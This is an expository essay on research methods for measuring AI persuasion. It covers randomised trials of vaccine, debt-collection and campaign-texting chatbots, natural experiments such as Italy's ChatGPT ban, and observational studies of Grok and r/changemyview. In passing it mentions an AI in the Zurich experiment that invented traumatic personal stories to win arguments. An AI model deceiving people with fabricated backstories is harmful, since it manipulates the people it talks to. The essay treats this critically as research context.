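Researchers cannot make people talk to a chatbot outside a survey, but they can randomly choose whom to invite. The best example is a 2024 trial in China, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and in urban and rural Anhui. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical cancer, and most Chinese families pay for the vaccine themselves. For two weeks, one group had access to a chatbot based on a large language model, while the other received usual care.

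By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the control group. The chatbot group was also much more likely to have consulted a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%). Both effects are large, and vaccination costs money, but the vaccination result is based on roughly 92 girls in the chatbot group and 25 in the control group. The control group received nothing comparable, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of being reminded about the vaccine for two weeks.

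The researchers randomised 180 school classes instead of individual parents. This is sensible because parents in the same class talk to each other, and those with the chatbot might pass on what it said. But parents in the same class also resemble each other, which makes the estimates less precise. With $m$ people per class and a correlation of $\rho$ between classmates' outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. There were about 15 parents per class, so a hypothetical correlation of 0.05 would give a factor of 1.7, and the 2,671 parents would provide about as much precision as 1,580 independent ones.

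The difference of 5.3 percentage points is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to the chatbot, whether or not a parent used it. A health authority needs this figure to decide whether to offer the chatbot. To learn how talking to the chatbot affects people, researchers need the complier effect, which is the average effect on those who use it because they were assigned to it.

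If the invitation does nothing for people who ignore it, the average over everyone invited is the take-up rate times the effect on users, plus zero for the rest. Rearranging gives

$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{take-up rate}}$$

If half the parents had used the chatbot (an invented figure), the complier effect would be 5.3 / 0.5 = 10.6 points.

This division is valid only if the invitation affects the outcome solely through the chatbot. A message from a school about the HPV vaccine could easily prompt a parent to book an appointment without opening the chatbot, and the formula would wrongly count that booking as an effect of the chatbot. One parent's assignment must also not affect another's outcome, which is why the researchers kept classes together. Finally, the method assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages, for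 instance by using the chatbot only if not invited to.

The formula also holds only if the control group has no access to the chatbot, which is a reasonable assumption for a purpose-built tool but not for ChatGPT. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys showing that 10 to 15% of Americans already use chatbots to learn about elections. When some of the control group use a chatbot, researchers must divide the invitation's effect by the difference in take-up between the groups. If 40% of an invited group and 13% of the control group asked a chatbot about the election, and the invitation changed some outcome by 2 points, the complier effect would be 2 / 0.27 = 7.4 points. That estimate would apply only to people who asked a chatbot because they were invited. Those who would have used one anyway might respond differently.

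Inviting people to talk with neutral chatbots has had less effect on their politics. In three experiments described by Macdonald (2026) for the University of Toronto, the political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation to talk with a chatbot about where the parties stood. Participants' knowledge of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed.

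Sevi suggests that young people may not want to align with a party while American politics is so polarised. A simpler explanation is that the team designed the chatbot to be neutral. The result still helps interpret survey experiments, which suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. If people can learn this much without changing their vote, the persuasion probably depends on choosing information that favours one side.

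### Asking the community first

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research points out that Reddit communities have long worked with scientists. Its examples include CivilServant, a project that runs community-led experiments, and r/AskHistorians, which has a written policy for researchers who want to study it.

Matias (2019), in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*, worked with the moderators of r/science to post the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Posting the rules made newcomers' comments more than 8 percentage points more likely to comply and increased the number of newcomers who took part by 70% on average. The moderators themselves wanted to know the effect, and they could have posted the rules without any researchers.

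No prominent experiment on AI persuasion has been run this way, but one could work on a forum like r/changemyview. The moderators would agree to the plan and announce it, and users could opt out. Software would then add an AI reply to a random half of the remaining posts, and researchers would record whether each poster awarded a delta to anybody. The software would randomise posts instead of readers because everyone who opens a discussion sees the same replies.

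Such an experiment would not have to be larger than the Zurich one. Suppose that 42% of posts produce a delta without AI, as in the earlier example. If the Zurich researchers had left half of their 1,061 posts alone, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 8.5 percentage points. An AI as persuasive as their headline result suggested should produce an increase at least that large.

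The moderators of r/changemyview say they would have refused the Zurich experiment, and they might refuse this one too. A community with no ban on AI might agree, particularly if it was considering one. However, its members would know that some replies came from AI, and its willingness to host the experiment would make it unusual.

### Working with a company

Companies that already use AI to persuade people can easily randomise its use, and some do so routinely. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to phone borrowers who are late with a payment. The borrowers hadn't agreed to take part in research, but they would have received the calls anyway.

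Each month the lender set aside for testing a random 10% of overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI called the borrowers for a random half of these debts from the second to the fifth day, and people called the rest. From the sixth day, people called everyone, so the groups differed only in who had made the first calls.

The researchers measured the value of the repayments as a share of the amount overdue.

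| Days after the payment was due | AI's shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.8 points hardly shrank over the next 11 months, even though people had taken over all the calls. Borrowers whom AI had called first were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next twelve monthly payments. A few days of AI calls seem to have slightly damaged the lender's relationship with its customers for a year, and researchers would not have found this effect with a survey experiment.

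Part of the early gap arose because human callers phoned borrowers nearly one more time a day than the AI did. But the AI also did worse on the first call a borrower answered. Borrowers who spoke to it were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay the same day, and they broke more of the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

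These results seem to contradict the donation experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI over three times as effective as professional canvassers. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. The lender's AI dates from 2021 and 2022, followed a script, sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and had an obviously synthetic voice. It also asked people for money they didn't want to part with, whereas participants in the donation experiment were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

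Repeating the lender's experiment with a modern language model would settle some of this. Futurism reports that one start-up, Altur, already places more than 2.5 million debt-collection calls a month with AI agents. That figure shows that lenders are buying the service, but not whether it recovers more money than human callers would or how it affects borrowers' later payments.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer's own experiments with seven uses of generative AI. In one, 44,614 shoppers who asked a pre-purchase question in September or October 2023 got either an AI agent or an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The retailer needed this comparison because the automatic message was its normal practice. But it is a poor test of persuasion, since a shopper may buy a kettle simply because the agent confirmed that it fits the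 socket.

### Tests that companies run on themselves

The experiments with shoppers and borrowers are A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives its customers different versions of a service. Developers of AI assistants could learn a lot about persuasion this way, for example by randomly varying how readily an assistant offers its opinion and looking at what users ask or buy over the following months. With 100 million users, they could detect even a tiny effect.

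A test of two versions can measure only the difference between them. If both versions of an assistant make users 3 points more favourable to some policy, the test will show no effect. To measure the assistant's total influence, the company would have to withhold it from some people, and many of them would use a competitor's instead.

A short test can also make a change in timing look like a change in behaviour. The Chinese lender upgraded its AI callers five times, each time randomly assigning debts to the old or new version. The biggest improvement, in autumn 2021, raised the amount collected by the fifth day by 3 percentage points. But the human callers who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less, because the better AI had left them with the harder cases, and the totals ended up about the same. If the lender had stopped counting on the fifth day, it would have credited the new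 version with money it would have collected anyway.

Outsiders rarely see the results of companies' A/B tests. Facebook's 2012 experiment was an A/B test that became public because the researchers wrote a paper about it, and the reaction gave other companies little reason to publish theirs.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Several firms have been selling chatbots to campaigns ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, to hold text conversations with voters. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes the opening message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign supplies the material the chatbot may use and can read the transcripts afterwards.

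One such firm, the Democratic consultancy Vector Political, says in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it has sent over 3 million texts, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or 1.17%. Other campaigns had similar rates. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%. In April's Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters and received over 10,000 responses, or 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

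Suppose that 1.17% of the people texted have a conversation, and that the conversation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to vote. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.0117 × 5 = 0.058 points. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two equal groups in a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of $p$, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. With $p$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.00058, $n$ is about 11.5 million. The firm would have to text nearly four times as many people as it has sent texts, and leave another 11.5 million alone.

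The sample has to be so large because 99 of every 100 people don't take up the treatment and so add only noise. If take-up falls by a factor of 100, the average effect falls by the same factor, and detecting it takes 10,000 times as many people.

The solution is to randomize people only after they reply. Everyone gets the same opening text. When someone answers, software randomly assigns them to either the persuasive conversation or a neutral one, which should avoid the subject of voting. After the election, the researchers look up both groups in the public records of who voted. They still count people who left halfway through in their assigned group, to keep the comparison fair. Because the comparison includes only people who replied, the researchers can detect the full 5-point effect with about 1,570 people per group. At a reply rate of 1.17%, a campaign could recruit both groups with about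 270,000 texts.

| Who is randomised | Difference to detect (pp) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 0.058 | 11.5 million |
| Everyone, if each person gets three texts | 0.175 | 1.3 million |
| People who reply | 5 | 1,570 |
| People who reply, with a weaker effect | 1 | 39,200 |

The second row covers the possibility that voters received more than one text. If the 3 million texts went to a million voters, three each, the take-up rate would be 3.5% and the experiment would need only a ninth as many people. The last row assumes the conversations raise turnout by 1 point, because 5 points may be optimistic. In that case, the experiment would need more than twice the firm's 35,000 conversations.

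A campaign may be reluctant to use half of its hard-won replies for small talk. It could instead give two thirds of people the persuasive conversation, as the retailer did with its chatbot. It would then need only 12.5% more people in total to measure the effect as precisely as with an even split.

Randomising after the reply also keeps the opening text from biasing the estimate of the complier effect. The opening text in Wisconsin mentioned Taylor's record and reminded people that they could vote on Tuesday, which might have influenced voters who never replied. If such a text raised turnout by 0.02 points among everyone who received it, the intention-to-treat effect would rise from 0.058 to 0.078 points, and dividing by the take-up rate would give a complier effect of 6.7 points instead of 5. An effect too small for almost any experiment to detect would inflate the estimate by a third. When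 randomisation follows the reply, both groups have read the same text, so its effect cancels out.

Researchers still struggle to find out whom people voted for, because they have to ask and few people answer. If one in ten responded to a survey after the election, an experiment that needs 3,140 answers would require 31,400 conversations, almost as many as Vector has had with all its clients' voters combined.

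### What the firms' figures can show

As of early October 2026, no campaign or firm appears to have published a randomised trial of these chatbots. Campaigns and firms offer counts, anecdotes and election results instead.

Taylor's easy win is very weak evidence of the chatbot's effect, and so is the record of the group that texted voters for her, which had earlier supported three successful candidates for Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. If 10,000 people replied and each became 5 percentage points more likely to vote for Taylor, she gained about 500 votes in a race that wasn't close.

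The counts need checking. Vector's Marty Santalucia told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond to texts. At that rate, the 2.5 million texts he reported at the time would have produced at least 125,000 responses, but he counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both figures could be right if most responses are a single word, such as a request to stop. In that case, a researcher has to decide in advance whether "stop" counts as take-up, because the complier effect depends on it.

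Santalucia also says that 10 to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, a rate few human canvassers could match. This suggests that some voters enjoy the conversation, but people who chat for an hour with a candidate's chatbot may already like the candidate.

Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100. A high average could mean that the chatbot persuades people or that supporters are more likely to reply. Comparing the scores with those of voters who had a neutral conversation would not help much, because people reveal less about their politics when nobody asks. A campaign would do better to survey both groups a week later.

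Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, although in the 2025 survey experiments this method did worse than simply instructing a chatbot to persuade. Vector could be right that voters respond differently on their own phones, where a chatbot that opens with many facts may not get a second reply. Vector has enough conversations to test this, as detecting a 2-point difference in turnout between the two approaches would take about 9,800 people in each group.

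Experiments on older methods suggest that effects will be small. Vote Forward, whose volunteers write letters to voters, tested two kinds of letter in Wisconsin's 2023 Supreme Court election (*Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*). Its "social" letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and its "political" letters by 0.1, which the group considers too small to interpret. People who got the political letters were already more than twice as likely to vote as those who got the social letters, so their turnout had less room to rise.

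A larger campaign in Texas did not increase trust in elections. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes how Kousser and colleagues studied about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a model had identified as likely to distrust elections. They assigned roughly half to receive videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. The researchers could measure turnout for everyone but trust for only about 6,400 people, which again shows that actions are much easier to observe than opinions.

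### What permission costs

Requiring permission narrows the range of people in an experiment. Users of Chopra and colleagues' app had joined a survey panel and then expressed interest in AI news. Texting experiments that randomly assign people after they reply don't need a panel, but they cover only about one recipient in a hundred. This narrower range is a serious problem for predicting the effect of an assistant that everyone uses, but it hardly matters to a campaign whose chatbot talks only to people who reply.

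Needing permission also limits which aims researchers can test. Schools will help test a chatbot that promotes vaccination, and lenders will test one that collects debts. No respectable partner will test a chatbot that invents a traumatic past to win an argument, so experiments run with permission provide little evidence about the dishonest uses that worried the Zurich researchers.

Partners can also decide what the public learns. Javaid reports that firms selling AI texting find their clients unwilling to go public about it, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because nobody knows how voters will react. If partners release only successes, the published results will exaggerate the effects even when every experiment is sound. For example, if the true effect is 1 point in the design with 1,570 people per group, only an estimate above 3.5 points would be statistically significant,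 so every published success would be at least three and a half times the true effect. Researchers can guard against this by registering the experiment publicly and getting a written guarantee that they can publish the results, both before it begins. Vote Forward's report on its disappointing letters shows that some organisations will accept such terms.

Finally, people who know they are in a study may behave differently. This problem is largest for volunteers with an app or extension, and smallest for customers and voters, who usually don't know about the randomisation. Voters may know they are texting with an AI, because North Dakota and California require campaigns to say so in the first message, and this disclosure could change who replies.

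Paying participants can also affect their behavior. When Chopra and colleagues stopped paying people to use their app, everyone used it less, but those who still opened it chose much the same kinds of article as before. A persuasion experiment could test the effect of awareness just as directly. All the volunteers would agree that an AI may contact them in the next six months, and a random half would get a reminder of the study the day before it does. If the reminder doesn't affect how much the AI changes their views, knowing about the study probably matters less than researchers fear.

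## Observing AI persuasion without intervening

In the spring of 2023, Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks while people in neighbouring countries kept using it. No ethics committee would have let researchers impose such a block, but once a regulator had done so, researchers could study the effects without manipulating anybody. This is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others in a nearly random way. The reliability of the results depends on how close to random that exposure is.

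### Before and after

The simplest method is to compare people before and after a change. Suppose a state-backed propaganda site starts writing its articles with AI in September, and its daily readership doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 by November. Crediting the AI with the increase assumes that readership would otherwise have stayed at 10,000. If a war broke out in October and similar sites with human writers also doubled their readership, the AI may have had no effect. The operators also choose when to adopt AI, and they may do it just as they receive a larger budget, which could itself raise readership. Even a sound estimate would measure only the AI's effect on readership, not whether readers believed the articles.

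Adding a group that the change did not affect gives a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the average outcome in the affected group and $U$ the average in the unaffected one. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if nothing had happened. In an invented example, a country loses its chatbot and support for some policy rises from 50 to 53, while support in a neighbouring country rises from 50 to 51. The formula gives an effect of +2. But if support in the first country would have risen by 4 points anyway because of a local scandal, the true effect was −1 and the estimate has the wrong sign.

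Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, applied the method to the Italian ban, comparing TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. Their larger 2026 version, which Miller (2026) describes in *How generative AI is changing the volume and tone of consumer reviews*, covers 4,909 hotels and adds Spain and Greece to the comparison group. During the ban, the number of Italian reviews written on desktop computers fell by about 2% relative to the other countries, and their average length fell by about 9%.

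The cleverest part of the design is the comparison between desktops and phones. ChatGPT had no mobile app at the time, so Gu and Spann expected the ban to affect mainly people at a computer, and it did. Easter fell in the second week of the ban and may have filled hotels in Rome more than those in Berlin. The comparison with phones might detect this, since Easter visitors write reviews on phones too. Gu and Spann also tested a false, earlier start date for the ban and found no effect, but that test cannot detect the effect of a holiday that fell during the real ban.

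The study measures what people wrote, so it shows how the method works but not that AI persuaded anyone. Other researchers used the same ban to study work and business. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian firms and found that those more exposed to the technology underperformed the less exposed by around 9% during the ban. Comparing firms within one country removes the effect of national shocks such as Easter, but it assumes that the two groups' share prices would otherwise have moved together, and technology shares often move for reasons that don't affect other firms.

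National polls would have been a poor way to measure the ban's effect on opinions, even if pollsters had been ready for it. If one Italian in twenty used ChatGPT, and losing it changed users' opinions on some issue by 1 point on average, the national average would move by 0.05 points. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting that shift would take about 11 million respondents in each of four polls, before and after the ban in both Italy and a comparison country. Surveying the same users before and after the ban would take far fewer people, about 2,800 in each country if each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.9. But someone would have had to recruit them before the ban, which nobody expected.

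Taking a chatbot away also does not undo the persuasion that has already happened. A user whom ChatGPT convinced of something in March could still believe it in April. A study of the ban therefore estimates what four more weeks of use would have added, compared with whatever people did instead. Some Italians will also have got round the ban with a virtual private network.

### Launches and outages

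Companies often launch an assistant in one country after another, which lets researchers compare countries that have it with countries that don't have it yet. This comparison is valid only if the order of the launches is unrelated to how opinion would have changed without the assistant, but a company may well start with the countries where interest in politics or technology is growing fastest.

Effects that build up over time create a subtler problem. In an invented example, support would have stayed at 50 in both countries without the assistant.

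| Country | Launch | Support in spring | Support in summer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spring | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| B | Summer | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The assistant raised support in country B by 2 points. A researcher who uses country A as the comparison group will find no effect, because support in A is still rising from its own launch. Comparing B only with countries that do not yet have the assistant avoids this problem, but no such countries remain after the last launch.

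A similar comparison is possible when a feature appears on one website but not on its rival. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Review Summary*, compared reviews of matched hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia around the introduction of AI-written summaries of earlier reviews. After the summaries were introduced, reviews were fewer and shorter, and gave higher ratings. This study comes closer to measuring persuasion than the Italian one, because people could read the AI's text before giving their own opinion. But the average rating could have risen either because the summaries made guests think better of their hotels or because they discouraged disappointed guests from writing reviews.

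Outages are useful to researchers because they are brief and accidental, but their timing is not always random. Suppose 40% of posts on a debating forum normally end with the poster changing their mind, but only 30% do on the night of a televised election debate, with or without AI. If a chatbot fails on debate night because too many people are using it, a researcher who compares that night with a normal one will wrongly credit the chatbot with 10 percentage points of persuasion. The researcher should instead compare it with other debate nights, when the chatbot was working.

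Users of X can bring the chatbot Grok into a public discussion by tagging it. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, found that it answers only 62% of requests, leaving thousands unanswered. Researchers could compare what people do when Grok answers with what they do when it doesn't, for instance whether they delete a false claim they had repeated. This comparison would work if requests went unanswered at random, but not if Grok were less likely to answer confused or hostile requests, whose senders probably behave differently anyway.

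### When people choose to use AI

Usually there is no ban or outage to study, but researchers can still match AI users with similar non-users and compare their outcomes.

The best-known case is a 2023 study of consumer complaints by Shin and Kim, which Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Shin and Kim analysed more than 780,000 complaints and also had 210 participants evaluate 20 complaints written by ChatGPT. According to the summary, AI-generated texts had a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time, against 36.4% for human ones. It is not clear from the summary whether those rates describe real complaints or the participants' evaluations. This matters because a real company's decision has consequences that a participant's evaluation lacks, but only the evaluations come from a controlled comparison.

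Real complaints to businesses are valuable evidence because the business loses something by giving in. But people who write with AI may already be better at complaining. Suppose experienced complainants win 50% of the time and inexperienced ones 30%, whether or not they use AI. If a larger share of AI users are experienced, AI users will win more often even though AI has no effect.

| | Chance of winning | Share of AI users | Share of other people |
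|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Inexperienced | 30% | 40% | 70% |

AI users win 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% of the time, and everyone else wins 36% of the time. That is almost the gap in the summary, even though AI has no effect in this example. Matching people by experience would remove the gap, but only if the records show who is experienced. The records are unlikely to show who kept the receipts, so researchers probably couldn't match people on that.

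Researchers can account for some differences between people by comparing each person with their earlier self. Knight and Bart (2023) did this in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, a study of restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon, and found that AI use was associated with lower quality, contrary to earlier laboratory evidence. The comparison removes the influence of reviewer traits that stay the same, such as education, but not of those that change. For example, if a reviewer lost interest in reviewing and her reviews went from earning ten helpful votes to six, the method would wrongly attribute the drop to AI if she had started using it in the same month.

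In a later version, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) added three preregistered studies. Telling readers that AI had written a review lowered their opinion of its quality, whether or not the label was true. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the review as based on a verified customer's experience. Labels made no detectable difference in the experiment on AI-written policy messages described earlier. A plausible reason is that readers can judge a policy argument without relying on its author, while a restaurant review has little value unless it is based on a real visit.

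### Grok's public replies

Most conversations with chatbots are private, but Grok's replies on X are public, which gives researchers an unusual chance to observe how people use a chatbot. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and replies from the feature's first 12 weeks, March to May 2025. About four in five requests were replies in an existing discussion. Users asked for information in 36.6% of requests, asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%, and challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one in 12.5%. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges.

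Many people used Grok, but 76.8% of them asked it only once. The median reply received 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so Bobek and colleagues conclude that hardly anyone but the person asking reads it. That is probably true of most replies, but total exposure depends on the average, and a few popular replies can account for most of the views. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) report an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply in *@GrokSet*, a dataset of 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok. The two samples differ, but a median of zero likes is compatible with an average near 39 when a few replies receive most of the likes.

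Even simple counts of fact-checking requests differ between studies. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, identified 1.67 million English-language requests to the bots Grok and Perplexity to check a fact. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, less than half the share that Bobek and colleagues found for verification. The two studies covered different months and languages and classified requests differently.

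For many disputed posts on X, Grok's answer is the only correction readers will find from one of the platform's own systems. X's other system, Community Notes, displays a volunteer's note once raters with differing views agree that it helps. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about displayed such a note. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers gave readers a way to check them by naming a source or including a link.

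People's reactions to Grok are harder to interpret than their use of it. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts get 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same discussion, and see this as a failure to win social standing. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone who accepts an answer has less reason to reply to it. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections of false claims. Within a day, 72% of the corrections that people wrote themselves had attracted a personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had. But users chose how to make their corrections, and those who used Grok may be less combative to begin with. The absence of an attack also doesn't show that anyone believed the correction.

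Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted Grok's answers. Renault and colleagues had data on 1.67 million real requests, but they needed a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to measure changes in belief. In that experiment, the AI's fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies, although reactions to Grok split along party lines when participants knew which model had written the fact-checks.

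### Counting conversations

Platforms routinely log every message, which records users' exposure to AI but mostly not whether it persuaded them. Nobody logs what a user believed beforehand, let alone what she would have believed without the conversation. Exposure data can therefore supply the reach and engagement terms in the population formula given earlier, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the effect per conversation.

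Chat logs are the most detailed record. Migliarini and colleagues list two large public collections: WildChat, with 2.6 million messages from about 205,000 users, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 2 million from about 210,000. Both come from free public chatbots, the second on a website for comparing models, so neither is a fair sample of how people use an assistant at home. Logs can show how often people raise politics and how often the chatbot takes a side. But they don't record what users think or do after the conversation, and a user who types "good point" may be agreeing only out of politeness.

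Donated chat histories could connect what a chatbot said to a person with what the person later thought. Many chatbots let users download their history, which they can then give to researchers who also survey them every few months. But donors are volunteers and can leave out conversations that embarrass them. They also don't choose their questions at random. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control may have just received a rent increase, which could change her opinion even if the chatbot had no effect.

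Surveys reach people who would not donate their chats. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports that half of Americans were using language models in January 2025. The true figure was probably higher because, as the center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* points out, these models are now built into email, documents and social media, where people may use them without knowing it. Survey questions about elections have the same problem. A voter who reads an AI summary above her search results may truthfully answer that she has never asked a chatbot about politics.

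Surveys of chatbot use also don't record what the chatbot said, and campaigns are now trying to influence that. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver whose race chatbots did not recognise as real. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online election guide, so that chatbots would have information about it. A researcher could date a change like this and compare voters' knowledge of the race before and after it with knowledge of similar races elsewhere. But a candidate who makes this effort is probably also knocking on more doors, which could also increase voters' knowledge of the race.

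### What old arguments can show

The archives of r/changemyview contain arguments and a record of whether they worked, because users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The most widely used collection runs from January 2013 to August 2015. According to *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026), it contains 20,436 posts, just over a million comments and 11,643 deltas, or about one delta for every 87 comments.

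Researchers have used r/ChangeMyView to study which arguments succeed. In *Change My View?*, comments that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to win a delta, and those that attacked the poster's reasoning were less likely to. Appeals to logic and evidence had a small negative association with success. This seems to conflict with the survey experiments in which information worked best, but the commenters chose their own strategies. They may concede more when they nearly agree with the poster, and cite statistics when the poster is stubborn. The experiments are better evidence of what causes persuasion, at least for chatbots.

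Nabhani and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the archives, which found that comments containing stories were not much more successful than others. This is only a weak reason to doubt that invented personal stories explain most of the AI's deltas in the Zurich experiment, because the AI could tailor a story to each post.

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) had older language models answer archived posts. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the AI's answer more likely to change the poster's view than a human comment that had actually changed it. Two of the three models were small open ones that today's systems far surpass, so I doubt they were that persuasive. More likely, the crowdworkers were rewarding fluency and courtesy. Nearly all the AI's answers expressed trust in the poster, often using the phrase in the paper's title, whereas few of the successful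 human comments did.

Dönmez and Falenska chose posts from before 2016 because they could be certain that no language model had written them. Nobody can be certain of that for recent posts. Researchers can use the moderators' archive to remove the Zurich researchers' comments, but no list exists of the other people who have used AI on the forum without saying so. A study of how humans persuade each other may therefore include AI-written comments, and so may a "human" baseline from 2025 that researchers want to compare with AI.

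Software that detects AI text helps less than one might hope. Suppose AI wrote 5% of comments, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of human comments. It will flag 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25% of all comments, and more than half of those will be human. A researcher who knows both error rates can still recover the true share:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

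That is enough to measure exposure but not to identify which comments AI wrote, so comparing their success is much harder. If AI comments won deltas 10 percentage points more often than human ones and the detector's errors were random, the gap between flagged and unflagged comments would be only 4.8 points. If the detector tends to flag careful, formal human writing, and careful writers win more deltas, the comparison will wrongly attribute their success to AI. The error rates also change with each new model, so they have to be measured again.

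Older archives avoid the problem, but they cannot show how people argue now that they suspect each other of being bots. Companies also train models on this kind of public text, so a model asked to answer an old post may have already seen the winning reply.

### The ethics of watching

Researchers who only observe don't change anyone's opinion or invent trauma victims, so they avoid the worst objections to the Zurich experiment. The objection to profiling still applies. Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, but to do this they had to estimate the politics of people who had not told them. They used the estimates to describe groups, which is far less intrusive than using them to choose arguments for individuals. But a leaked file of usernames and estimated politics would do the same damage whatever its original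 purpose.

Researchers can reduce that risk by limiting what they share. Migliarini and colleagues replaced usernames with codes and released only the posts' identification numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to retrieve it from X. Posts that users have since deleted cannot be retrieved, which gives people some control over their words after a study ends. However, later researchers get a smaller sample, and, as with the deleted posts in the Zurich data, the missing posts are unlikely to be random.

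Private chats need more protection because people tell chatbots things they would never post. WildChat offered users free access to a chatbot in return for permission to collect their conversations. Removing names from such logs is not enough, because details such as a user's job, town and divorce can still identify her. Anthropic's Clio instead reports patterns in how people use Claude while keeping individual conversations private. Outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of what to count, and a company has little reason to count how often its assistant changes people's minds.

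The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as those to elections. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. X is large enough to be covered, so researchers could request data on who saw Grok's replies instead of relying on view counts. The Act was written for platforms and search engines, so access to data from a standalone chatbot depends on whether regulators treat it as one of these.

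Rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 allow data requests to include the results of A/B tests. For studying persuasion, these results may be more useful than any log, because the company has already assigned users to groups at random, which outages and bans only approximate. If X has ever shown Grok's answers more prominently to a random half of its users, researchers could use its records to study what those users went on to post and share, without having to experiment on anyone themselves.
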